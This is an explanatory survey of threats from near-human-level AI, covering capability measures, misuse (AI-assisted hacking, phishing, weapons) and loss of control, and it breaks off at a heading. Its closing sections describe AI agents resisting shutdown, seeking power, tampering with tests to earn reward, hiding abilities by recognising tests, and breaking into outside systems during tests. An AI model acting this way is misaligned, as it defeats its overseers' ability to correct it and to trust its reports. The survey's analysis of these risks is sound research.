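# New threats as AI approaches human-level ability across many domains

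## What near-human-level AI is and which threats are expected from it

Near-human-level AI matches skilled people on many kinds of cognitive tasks but still fails at some that people find easy. The strongest AI systems of late 2026 fit this description. Researchers, AI companies and governments expect such systems to bring threats that weaker ones did not pose: cyberattacks that need little human labour, large-scale influence operations, help with building weapons, AI systems that act outside anyone's control, and the concentration of power among a few people. Some of these harms have already begun. The case for expecting the others rests so far on arguments and tests, and specialists disagree about how likely they are.

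### General-purpose models and agents

AI systems approaching human-level ability are general-purpose. A single model writes prose, answers chemistry questions and repairs computer code, whereas older AI software did one job, such as playing chess. Developers create these models through deep learning instead of programming each ability by hand. A network of simple connected units processes a very large body of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, when the output is wrong. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. The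 most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models.

Unlike a chatbot, which answers and then waits, an AI agent pursues a goal over many steps. Developers connect a model to tools such as a browser or a command line, and the model takes in the result of each action before it produces the next. This matters for the study of threats because an agent can try to break into a network itself, while a chatbot can only tell a person how to do it.

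The threats also depend on who holds the model's weights. A developer that keeps them on its own servers can use safeguards, which are measures that stop the model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run or alter the model. Bengio and colleagues see large benefits in open weights for research and for users with little money. But nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, its safeguards are easier to remove, and the developer cannot see when it is misused.

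### What "human-level" can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with something like the full breadth of human ability. In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a grid for classifying AI systems on the way to AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the definitions of the grid's two axes. Performance, or depth, is how a system compares with people on a given task. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a chosen standard.

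*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines levels of AI performance. A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" at the 90th, a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system above every human. "Emerging" is the level below "Competent". Each label has a narrow and a general version. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, counts as a narrow Virtuoso. A general system has to perform at its level across most tasks, and the systems of 2024 reached only "Emerging". Autonomy, or how far a system acts without a person directing it, is a separate dimension (*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, 2026), so a very capable system may still do nothing until someone asks.

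The grid is hard to apply. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that it treats generality as all or nothing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, describes their alternative, which has five degrees of generality based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also finds that the grid does not specify clearly enough how percentiles relate to levels. A percentile means little unless a suitable group of people has done the same tasks, and according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), existing benchmarks lack robust comparisons with human performance.

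Even with perfect tests, a single level would describe these systems badly because their ability is jagged. They do some very hard things well and fail at others that look simple. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, report that the systems are weak at counting objects in a picture, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) measures this unevenness with psychological tests adapted for ten domains of human cognition, taking a well-educated adult as the standard. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with strong results in domains that depend on knowledge and a critical deficit in storing long-term memories.

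Those models are old now, but the pattern persists. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown claimed that it "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected users' reactions in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and found most of them negative. Users complained that the model solves extremely hard problems but then has trouble working out what they wanted. Brown was promoting his company's product and the complaints are anecdotes, but both could be true.

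### Exam questions and research judgment

Bengio and colleagues report that leading AI systems answer graduate-level science questions as well as specialists in the subject do, and have reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Three years earlier, when ChatGPT appeared, no system could reliably answer such science questions.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations of AI, a task that AI researchers do at work. METR's staff scored the results and judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

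The likely reason is how models are trained. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt a problem many times and strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding, and badly when success is ill-defined or takes months to show. The same is probably true of harmful tasks. Software can often check whether an attempt to break into a computer succeeded, but it is much harder to measure whether a propaganda campaign changed anyone's mind.

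AI's ability varies widely between tasks even within one occupation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents had a success rate of 79% on research tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25% on those that involved inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

Whether an AI system counts as near-human-level also depends on which humans it is compared with. *A Definition of AGI* uses a well-educated adult, Morris and colleagues use percentiles of skilled adults, and METR uses professionals who are new to the task. The same model can meet one of these standards and fall short of another. Near-human-level is therefore a range that AI systems enter one skill at a time, and for several threats a system's general level hardly matters. For example, a model that excels at finding software flaws is a danger to computer networks even if it is bad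 at unrelated tasks such as judging philosophy essays.

### How far the systems of late 2026 have come

Recently released frontier models include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Neon (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). The best-known measure of such models' ability is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent is expected to complete with a given reliability.

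METR first pays skilled professionals, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, to do a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Then an agent attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, so that the chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$ is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b\log t)}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are numbers that best fit that agent's record. The 50% horizon is the value of $t$ at which $p(t)$ equals one half. It measures difficulty and has nothing to do with how long the agent runs, which is usually much less time than a person needs. Nor does it mean that an agent completes every shorter task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes; on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

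METR (2026) wrote in a February progress report that even its enlarged task set was nearly saturated. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its estimated success rate is 50%, and this estimate becomes very uncertain when the model fails few tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, the uncertainty interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as the newsletter Understanding AI noted in April. Choices in the analysis also began to matter. When METR (2026) fixed a single modelling mistake, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. Since May, METR has warned that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with that task set.

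On 20 November METR published a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled their work *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that on the new version, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about one working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand, so they deserve some caution.

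Outside checks suggest that the trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty about human completion times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a plausible systematic error in the human times shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

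Nathan Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the benchmark is almost no guide to real work because a program scores every task, no other agents are involved and mistakes have consequences in few tasks. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), compares benchmark-based estimates with records from inside AI companies. After he adjusts those records for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times as long. People who know a project finish its tasks perhaps ten times faster than the newcomers METR measures, which explains part of the gap, but the rest seems real. OpenAI reports 46% success on tasks of two to four hours, which is impressive, but those tasks are much shorter than a working week.

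Witkin's conclusion is too sweeping, since METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, though at different absolute levels. But a one-week time horizon on tidy, self-contained software tasks does not justify assuming a week of competent work on other kinds of tasks, including harmful ones.

### The threats

Bengio and colleagues confine their review to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of general-purpose AI capabilities. Some of these are already causing documented harm; others are uncertain but could be severe. They sort them into three categories. Malicious use covers people who set out to do harm with AI. Malfunctions are failures of the systems themselves, from invented facts to loss of control. Systemic risks result from the widespread deployment of capable AI across society and the economy, such as lost jobs or weakened human judgment.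 (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for models that could cause harm on a large scale.)

Cyberattacks are one form of malicious use. AI systems can find flaws in software and write malicious code, and Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use them. It is still unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level above "High", according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

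An influence operation is an organised attempt to change what a public believes or does while hiding who is behind it. In experiments, AI-generated text can change beliefs as effectively as human-written text. Bengio and colleagues found real-world cases of AI manipulation, but not widespread use.

The main worry about weapons is biological and chemical agents. Models can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out in testing that the models would meaningfully help novices. The key measure is uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with AI than with their other resources, usually the internet. A novice with good instructions may still lack the materials, and nobody knows how much this holds people back.

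Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Based on evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were getting better at relevant ones, such as working autonomously. Models had also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities from testers. OpenAI reports more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

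Concentrated power is the danger that whoever controls the most capable AI could dominate everyone else, or even overthrow a government. Bengio and colleagues' review has no chapter on it, but one of the forewords mentions it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, who sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or a government falls. The magazine calls that timescale an outlier even among people who fear extreme risks, most of whom think in terms of a few years. It also describes many of these people's premises as hotly contested.

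### Kinds of evidence

The evidence for these threats is uneven. Bengio and colleagues consider it robust for harms from AI-generated media and for weaknesses in cybersecurity. Researchers have to rely on theory, modelling exercises and controlled laboratory studies for dangers that depend on future abilities.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Argument from how AI systems and people behave | Could this harm happen, and what would have to be true first? |
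| Threat model: a worked-out account of who could cause a harm, by which steps, and where AI would help | Which step holds attackers back today, and could AI remove it? |
| Capability test | Can this model do this task under test conditions? |
| Randomised trial, in which chance decides who works with AI | How much uplift do people get? |
| Record of real misuse, often a threat-intelligence report by a company or agency | What have attackers done that somebody noticed? |
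| Incident with an AI agent | What has an agent done without authorisation, and in what circumstances? |
| Expert forecast | How likely do informed people think an event is by a given date? |

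## Arguments about misuse: what cheap skilled labour gives an attacker

The oldest evidence for misuse threats is theoretical. Years before criminals had capable language models, researchers reasoned from the general properties of AI systems and the obstacles attackers face. Most serious attacks take skilled labour, which is expensive, slow and hard to recruit for a crime. If AI does skilled work cheaply, attacks should become easier to mount. Most people accept this but disagree about how large the effect is and whether defenders get the same help.

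### The 2018 forecast

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) is the best-known statement of the argument. The report had 26 authors and grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford. It covered only deliberate attacks using technology that already existed or looked plausible within five years. The impressive AI systems of the time recognised images, generated faces and played Go.

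The forecast starts from a few properties of AI. A trained system can often do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and can often repeat it many more times with more computing power or more copies. Some systems exceed human ability. AI can also keep attackers anonymous and distant from their victims. New methods spread quickly because researchers publish their papers and code. AI systems also have weaknesses of their own. For example, changing a few pixels in a picture of a stop sign can make software misread it, though any driver would still recognise it.

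Brundage and colleagues expected these properties to have three effects. Existing threats would expand because more people could carry out familiar attacks, they could do so more often, and more targets would be worth attacking. New threats would appear, partly because AI can do things no person can, such as steering every drone in a swarm, and partly because defenders who adopt AI take on its weaknesses. The character of attacks would also change, with attacks becoming more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems.

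This forecast holds only if adequate defences do not develop, which is an important condition. Brundage and colleagues analysed the long-run balance between attackers and defenders but did not settle it, and said that many disagreements remained among them. The forecast therefore predicts the direction of change but not its size. It depends very little on how any particular AI system works, so people still use it even though the systems of 2018 are long obsolete.

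### What changes for the attacker

Consider a criminal who attacks for profit. An attempt is worth making when

$$pV > c$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $V$ is what the victim would yield and $c$ is the cost of the attempt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tailored fraud takes ten hours of skilled work at \$50 an hour and succeeds one time in twenty. It costs \$500, so it pays only against victims who would yield more than \$10,000. If AI cuts the cost to \$1, it pays against anyone who would yield more than \$20. Many people are safe from elaborate fraud today simply because they aren't worth the effort, and cheap labour takes that protection away.

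Groups that want to do harm but lack the skill gain the most from expert-level AI. Some states and criminal groups already employ expert hackers. Terrorists and politically motivated hackers have mostly had little technical ability, according to Lohn's (2025) review, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. He argues that if expert-level AI spread widely, many more groups would have the expertise of the best state hackers. But simple attacks often work already, and in those cases extra skill adds little.

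AI agents can also be copied. A human expert can break into only so many networks at once, whereas an attacker with enough computing power can set a thousand agents to work on a thousand networks. Lohn gives the example of someone who wants to cause havoc in a region and doesn't much care how. Attacking the police station, the nearby dam, the electric grid and the fire department simultaneously improves the odds that at least one attack succeeds in time. But more attempts also mean more chances of discovery, and one discovery may let defenders trace the attacks to their source and disrupt the rest. Defenders can easily block a flood of attacks from a single machine, so the attacker needs many machines in many places, and acquiring them could become the new bottleneck.

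An attacker with AI also needs fewer accomplices, any of whom might give the plot away. If each of ten accomplices independently has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 40%. An attacker who can get the same work from software avoids that risk. For similar reasons, Brundage and colleagues expected individuals and small groups to be able to do more damage. They added that people may be more willing to attack when they neither see their victims nor fear being identified. They noted that even military drone operators, who watch their targets on a screen, frequently develop post-traumatic stress. That part of the argument is speculative, since it infers what attackers would do from how soldiers feel.

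An attacker who uses an AI model instead of human accomplices may still be observed, because the model's developer may be monitoring his account. He can avoid this monitoring by running an open-weight model on his own computer.

AI could also replace the human operator during an intrusion. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that intruders usually direct an attack through a communication link to the network, which defenders can detect. When Russian hackers got into many organisations through software made by the company SolarWinds, defenders uncovered the extent of the breach largely by identifying and redirecting this traffic. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged an Iranian nuclear facility, needed very little outside communication, but its makers needed years of intelligence about the exact machines inside.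 An AI agent that could adapt to whatever it found would need much less preparation. But it would have to run on the victim's hardware, and Lohn points out that a large model is hard to hide there.

Lastly, tailoring attacks to individual victims becomes almost free. Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to get passwords or money out of people, and spear phishing uses a message written for one particular victim. Attackers used to have to choose between mass phishing, which makes money despite a tiny success rate because sending messages costs nothing, and spear phishing, which works better but takes hours of research on each victim. Brundage and colleagues predicted that AI would weaken this trade-off, and that attackers might not even need to speak their victims' language. The prediction has held up well. In 2025, Withers reported that experts generally agreed that frontier models had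 helped attackers most with deceiving people.

### Why breadth matters

The effects so far concern single tasks, but a serious attack requires a series of tasks, and an attacker who fails at one usually fails altogether. This is the main reason to expect new threats from AI that is good at many things.

Imagine a novice who wants to steal money from a company. He has to research its staff, write a believable email, get an employee to reveal a password, get from that employee's account into the payment system, and move the stolen money out of reach. Say that his chances at these steps are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.5. If the steps are independent, his chance of getting through all of them is the product:

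$$P = 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 0.025$$

The numbers are invented, but they show how the value of help depends on where it comes.

| Help from AI | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Research, email and password raised to 0.95 each | 4.3% |
| Only the break-in to the payment system raised, from 0.1 to 0.5 | 12.6% |
| Every step except the break-in made certain | 10% |
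| Every step at 0.9 | 59% |

Raising one step's chance of success from $p$ to $q$ multiplies the overall chance by $q/p$. Improving a step that already succeeds nine times in ten can therefore multiply the overall chance by at most about 1.11, while improving one that succeeds one time in ten can multiply it by up to ten. An AI system that is merely competent at everything makes this novice 23 times as likely to succeed, while one that only writes superb emails barely helps him.

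By the same arithmetic, the jaggedness of current systems gives some protection. As long as AI cannot help with the break-in, the novice's chance never goes above 10%, however good the AI becomes at the other steps. But this protection could end abruptly, because years of progress on the easy steps would have little visible effect on the number of successful attacks, and then progress on one hard step would increase it a lot. Withers does not use this calculation, but he also expects the greatest effect when AI automates the last and most difficult parts of a cyber campaign.

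A similar limit applies to time, except that durations add up instead of multiplying. If reconnaissance takes 90 days and everything else takes 10, the campaign will still take 90 days even if everything else becomes instantaneous. Lohn therefore doubts that AI will speed up whole campaigns as much as it speeds up their parts.

AI improves a skilled attacker's chance of success by less. Someone who succeeds at each of the five steps 95% of the time already has a 77% chance overall, and raising every step to 99% brings it to 95%. AI mainly lets this person carry out more attacks. A forecast of "more attacks" can therefore mean attacks by people who could not have succeeded before or more attacks by those who already could, and the two require different defences.

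### Where the multiplication fails

Real steps are seldom independent, and the errors go in both directions.

Multiplying the average success rates for each step of an attack can overstate how much AI helps attackers, because people who are good at one step tend to be good at others. Suppose an attack has two steps, and half of all would-be attackers succeed at each step 90% of the time while the other half succeed only 10%. The average success rate is 50% at both steps, so multiplying the averages gives 25% for the whole attack. The true figure is 41%, because nearly all the successes come from the skilled half. If AI then raised everyone to 90% at both steps, the success rate for the whole attack would be 81%, which is about twice the true starting rate but more than three times the rate calculated from averages.

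Attackers can also try again, and AI makes repeated attempts cheaper at steps that allow them. If the novice gets ten independent attempts at the payment system, his chance at that step rises from 10% to 65%, and his overall chance from 2.5% to 16%, without any improvement in skill. If a program crashes on his own computer, he can run it again, but an alarm in the victim's network may end the attack, and scarce materials can run out.

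Lohn notes that the stages of an attack depend on one another and may recur. An intruder may need reconnaissance to get in and then again to prepare the next move. An attacker who needs the same skill twice has two chances to fail at it. If the novice had to get past two barriers as hard as the payment system, his chance of success would fall to a quarter of one percent. But attackers can often go around an obstacle. Instead of breaking into the payment system, the novice might persuade an employee to send the money. An AI system that suggests this lets him skip the hardest step, even if the system isn't good at that step itself.

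Copies of one model are even less independent than steps. If each attempt has a 2.5% chance of success, a hundred independent attacks on a hundred companies have a 92% chance of at least one success. But a hundred copies have the same blind spots. In the extreme case, either all of them succeed or none does, so the chance of any success stays at 2.5%, and any success means all hundred companies are breached at once. The expected number of successes is the same in both cases, but the problems are very different for a defender because insurers can handle many small thefts but not a rare simultaneous failure.

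The chain is most useful for finding the step that holds attackers back. Its percentages are only as reliable as the estimates used to calculate them, and quantified risk models need evidence for each estimate.

### Slow adoption

The best-known critics of the alarming view are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, but over decades and under human control. It argues that a new capability has no economic effect until companies build products with it and people change how they work. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years, until their owners rearranged the buildings and the work around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5%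 of working hours.

Misuse may not be as slow as adoption, because criminals face few of the obstacles that slow a hospital or a bank. They do not need a regulator's approval, and an AI tool that fails half the time may still be good enough for them. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. They instead base their case about misuse on the balance between attackers and defenders, and on society's ability to absorb attacks.

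If organisations adopt AI slowly and attackers don't, the attackers benefit, because the organisations are the ones that need defending. But attackers have been somewhat slow to change too. Withers observed in 2025 that they were still getting results from unsophisticated methods, which gave them little reason to switch. That will hold only as long as the old methods keep working.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes the comparison itself, arguing that gradual early effects do not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. This is logically correct, and the chain of steps gives an example of how a slow start could precede a sudden change, but it is not evidence that the sudden change will come. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economics but rejects their view of the risk, saying that AI acquires dangerous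 abilities that even its developers did not foresee. This is a real difficulty for any argument that relies on listing known attack steps and checking the defences at each.

### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that developers cannot do much to prevent misuse by changing the model, because whether a request is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. In their example, an attacker scans social media profiles for employees who have posted personal information, has a model write a persuasive email to each, and uses the passwords they reveal to take over accounts. The request for the email looks like one from a marketing department, so safeguards inside the model will either obstruct a lot of honest work or miss the attack. They conclude that the main defences belong at later stages of the attack, in email filters, browsers that block malicious sites,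 operating systems that prevent unauthorised access, and staff training.

This argument is about where to stop attacks, and it is compatible with the claim that AI makes them cheaper. It is convincing for phishing, but less so for requests that have few innocent uses, such as one for finished ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that refusals hinder casual attackers somewhat. But casual attackers gain the most from cheap expertise, so refusals may be more useful than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. A developer can also look at an account's activity as a whole instead of judging one email at a time, although Lohn warns that the number of users may make this impractical.

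A better objection to relying on refusals is that the protection they give may be brief. In their later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that open-weight models, whose safeguards can be removed, trail the best closed models by only a few months. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation, similarly says that restrictions on access may slow the spread of offensive capabilities but are unlikely to last. A delay of a few months can still be valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems.

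### Materials and practised hands

For biological weapons, the critics argue instead that information is only part of what an attacker needs. Kapoor and Narayanan say an attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and tacit know-how, which people acquire by practice and can't easily write down. In their first essay they say that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since much of the information is already online. Controls on dangerous materials work equally well whether the attacker learned from a chatbot or a library.

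They are saying that some steps in the chain have low probabilities that AI cannot raise. If so, those steps cap the overall chance of success however capable models become, just as the payment system capped the novice at 10%. The argument is strong for materials, because good advice cannot produce a substance that a supplier refuses to sell. It is weaker for know-how. A web search returns general instructions, but a model can answer questions about why a particular experiment failed, and some of what people call tacit skill may be the ability to diagnose such failures. Only trials can measure how far a lack of tacit skill holds novices back.

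Physical barriers can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Brundage and colleagues point out that the Islamic State began attacking from the air once hobby drones became cheap. Barriers also depend on controls that work. Kapoor and Narayanan call for better screening of synthetic biology orders and better tracking of access to dangerous materials, which suggests that the existing controls are insufficient.

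Hacking has no equivalent barrier because its materials are computers, software and network connections. This is one reason the arguments about attack and defence have concentrated on hacking.

### Whether defenders gain as much

AI that finds flaws in software is equally useful to attackers who want to exploit them and defenders who want to fix them. Narayanan and Kapoor think that giving both sides the tool often favours defenders, who can search their own systems before anyone else does. Their precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds other software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it crash. Fuzzers have been far better than people at this for years, and anyone can download them. Software became safer because defenders adopted fuzzers, funded most of their development and had better access to the systems they were testing.

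Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that such transitions can be painful. When malicious programs first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, putting schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk.

Lohn reviewed the wider debate and collected nine arguments that cyberspace favours defenders and nine that it favours attackers, then asked how AI would change each. Defenders design their own networks, can watch everything that happens on them and can share what they learn with one another. Attackers choose the target and the time, and one success may be enough in a campaign of many attempts. But in each attempt, an attacker usually has to get past several layers of defence, and a mistake at any layer can lead to detection. Lohn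 concludes that AI will strengthen some arguments on each side and weaken others, so no single answer covers the whole field.

Withers argues that if every organisation had expert-level AI, small ones could defend themselves as well as the best-protected companies do now, and might even become harder targets because they have less to protect. But specialists commonly hold that the best attackers can get into any network given enough time, and expert-level AI would let many more attackers reach that standard. Defenders gain the advantage only if the supply of flaws is limited, so that AI can find and fix most of them, or if they replace vulnerable software with programs that they can mathematically prove to be secure. Withers doubts the first condition because he thinks the supply of flaws in complex programs is effectively inexhaustible under current ways of writing software.

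Withers argues that AI could bring back the economics of human experts, whom defenders could never afford to employ everywhere. Traditional security software costs almost nothing to run, so a defender can use it everywhere. The most capable AI models are expensive to run and do better the longer they run. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a thorough search of one program costs \$1,000 and that a company uses 10,000 programs. The company would have to spend \$10 million to search them all, while an attacker could search ten of them for \$10,000 and needs only one serious flaw.

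There are good replies to the cost argument. The price of a given level of AI capability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, as Withers himself reports, so defenders can soon afford to run last year's best search on everything they own. Many companies also use the same programs, so one search by the maker can protect them all. Computing power may even favour the defender once an intruder is inside. Lohn notes that a defender can install powerful machines to analyse suspicious activity, while the intruder has to use a small model on the victim's hardware or send data out and risk detection. The cost argument is therefore strongest when attackers are searching for flaws before an attack, which they can do on their own computers, and for well-funded attackers with time to choose a target. Falling prices also help attackers. According to an article in Just Security, an online journal,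 more groups will be able to use autonomous hacking agents as the cost of running them declines.

Withers's second argument is that unreliable AI is more useful for attack than for defence. A defensive agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's server does serious damage, so the hospital will want it to be very reliable before letting it act without permission. A criminal whose agent crashes somebody else's server may not care. The argument fits reckless criminals better than governments, which have to consider that a misbehaving agent could provoke retaliation or expose secret methods.

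In 2025 Withers judged that AI had helped defenders on balance. He gave more space to the possibility that it would help attackers more because of how much harm that would do, not necessarily because the evidence for it was stronger. His report and Lohn's both describe AI systems much weaker than those of late 2026. Lohn's baseline was AI too unreliable to help unskilled people substantially, but OpenAI now rates its newest model "Critical" for cybersecurity. Any reassurance based on the tools' limits is therefore weaker, though it remains unclear whether attackers or defenders benefit more from better tools.

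The average balance between attackers and defenders may be the wrong measure, because some defenders are much weaker than others. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that the debate about AI-assisted defence does not match the reality for most companies. These "trailing-edge organizations" depend on old software, have too few security staff and struggle to follow best practice. A large technology company can have AI check its code as soon as a new model appears. A small manufacturer may be running a program whose maker no longer issues repairs, so finding flaws faster would not help it. The 2018 report describes the same problem in a fictional scenario. AI-assisted searches for flaws first make large companies safer, but a year or two later criminals adopt the method. Up-to-date computers mostly withstand the attack, while tens of millions of people with older phones and laptops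 have to pay a ransom.

AI could thus help defenders on average and still cause a wave of successful attacks on the people and institutions least able to protect themselves. The National Academies compare the present to the late 1990s, when companies connected their computers to the internet faster than they learned to secure them. They think AI may eventually shift the balance towards defenders if investment and coordination are sustained. Kapoor and Narayanan want much the same investment but acknowledge that the United States government has not been good at this kind of work.

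Defence is harder outside computing. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines within days, but a vaccine takes months at best to develop and distribute, and there is no fix for someone's belief in a convincing lie. Brundage and colleagues expected protecting people from manipulation to be much harder than protecting computers from attack. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of defensive AI in these fields are screening for dangerous genetic sequences and detecting coordinated influence campaigns. Both have to catch an attack early because much of the damage is hard to undo.

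## Arguments about AI outside control, concentrated power and faster research

Even without criminals or terrorists, an AI system might act against its developer's wishes, people who lawfully control AI might use it to seize power, and AI that speeds up AI research might make every other expected threat arrive sooner. Nobody has yet permanently lost control of a very capable AI system or used one to overthrow a government, so the arguments for the first two dangers rest on premises that people can dispute individually. Companies have begun to measure AI's effect on research, but the results are hard to interpret.

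### Why an agent might resist correction

An agent that pursues almost any goal over many steps does better with more money, computing power and access to other systems. It also can't reach the goal if somebody shuts it down or changes the goal. This is true even if the agent has no emotions or survival instinct. If an operator tells an agent to keep a website running whatever happens, an engineer who tries to switch the agent off is an obstacle to that task, just as a broken server is.

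The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote the classic version of the argument, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some important tasks, make and carry out plans, and have an accurate picture of what they could do with more power. His argument has six premises:

1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
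2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This continues until humanity has permanently lost nearly all its power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

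Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true. He multiplied these probabilities to get about 5%, and later raised that estimate to more than 10%.

The premises about feasibility and incentives look stronger now than they did in 2022, because companies already sell agents that plan and that beat skilled people at some tasks. Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. One reason to believe it is that developers can't write a goal directly into a model. They can only reward behaviour, and different goals may produce the same behaviour during training. An agent that earns a reward whenever its code passes a set of tests may learn to write good code or to tamper with the tests.

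A flawed goal may also stay hidden while the agent is weak. Suppose an agent values successful resistance to correction at 1, failed resistance at 0, and giving way at 0.3. Resisting is the better plan only when its chance of success is above 30%. An agent with a 10% chance gives way, and a more capable agent with a 50% chance resists, although their goals are identical. If real agents worked like this, years of obedience from weaker systems would be weak evidence that stronger ones would obey.

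But this calculation assumes a fixed goal and a planner that weighs every option against it, and real agents may not work that way. Language models learn first from human writing and then from examples of helpful behaviour, which may produce a system that does each task roughly as asked and has no aim beyond it. Such a system would gain nothing by resisting correction. Narayanan and Kapoor make a more practical objection in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that an AI system will have to prove reliable in less important work before anyone lets it make important decisions, and that one that took its instructions too literally would fail at that stage.

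The best reply to the doubt about goals is that a single long task and a forbidden shortcut are enough for an agent to cause trouble, even if it has no lifelong ambition. In 2026, agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. Practice in less important work would miss a flaw that appears only when resistance would succeed, especially if the model can recognise a test. These replies make it likely that some agents will exceed their instructions. They give much weaker support to Carlsmith's fifth premise, because cheating on one task requires far less capability than taking power from everybody and keeping it.

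### When the work outruns human checking

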